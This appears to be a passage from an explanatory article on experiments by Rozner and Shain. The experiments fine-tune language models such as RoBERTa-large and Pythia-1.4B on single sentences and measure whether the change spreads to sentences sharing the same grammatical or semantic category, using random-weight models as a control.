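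Rozner and Shain compared trained models with versions with random weights to see whether this mattered. In one experiment, they taught RoBERTa-large to drop the ending "-er" from a word in one sentence. The ending turns a verb into a noun in "teacher" and makes a comparison in "taller". The table shows how far the change spread to other words, measured as the average change in log-odds.

| Model | Words with the same use of "-er" | Words with the other use |
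|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.73 | 0.003 |
| Random weights | 0.56 | 0.75 |

In the trained model, the odds of dropping the ending rose by a factor of about 5.6 for words with the same use of "-er" and hardly changed for the others. The change also spread in the untrained model, which had random weights, but only between words that shared a token, whichever use of "-er" they had. The method can therefore pick up superficial overlap, and the comparison with the untrained model is needed to show that training replaced this overlap with a grammatical distinction.

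The results were similar for 20 nouns with several meanings, such as "square". The researchers scored how much more the change spread within a meaning than between meanings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Five trained models scored 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for their untrained versions.

They also followed Pythia-1.4B through its training, using sentences such as "I know who the man liked." The sentence can end there because "who" is the object of "liked". With "that" instead of "who", "liked" would need an object after it, such as "him". They fine-tuned the model to continue the first kind of sentence with "him", then tested it on other constructions with a missing object. To rule out repetition, the words they compared in the test were different from those in the altered example.

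After 512 training steps, the change spread about equally to sentences with and without a missing object. By step 2,000, it had begun to spread more to sentences with a missing object, and by the end of training the difference was large. The model's overall ability to predict text hardly changed, so the fine-tuning had not simply damaged the model.

These experiments are direct evidence that learning about one sentence affects others of the same kind. They don't show where the model stores the distinction, because the fine-tuning could change any weight. Rozner and Shain suggest limiting the change to particular layers or components, which would help locate the distinction.
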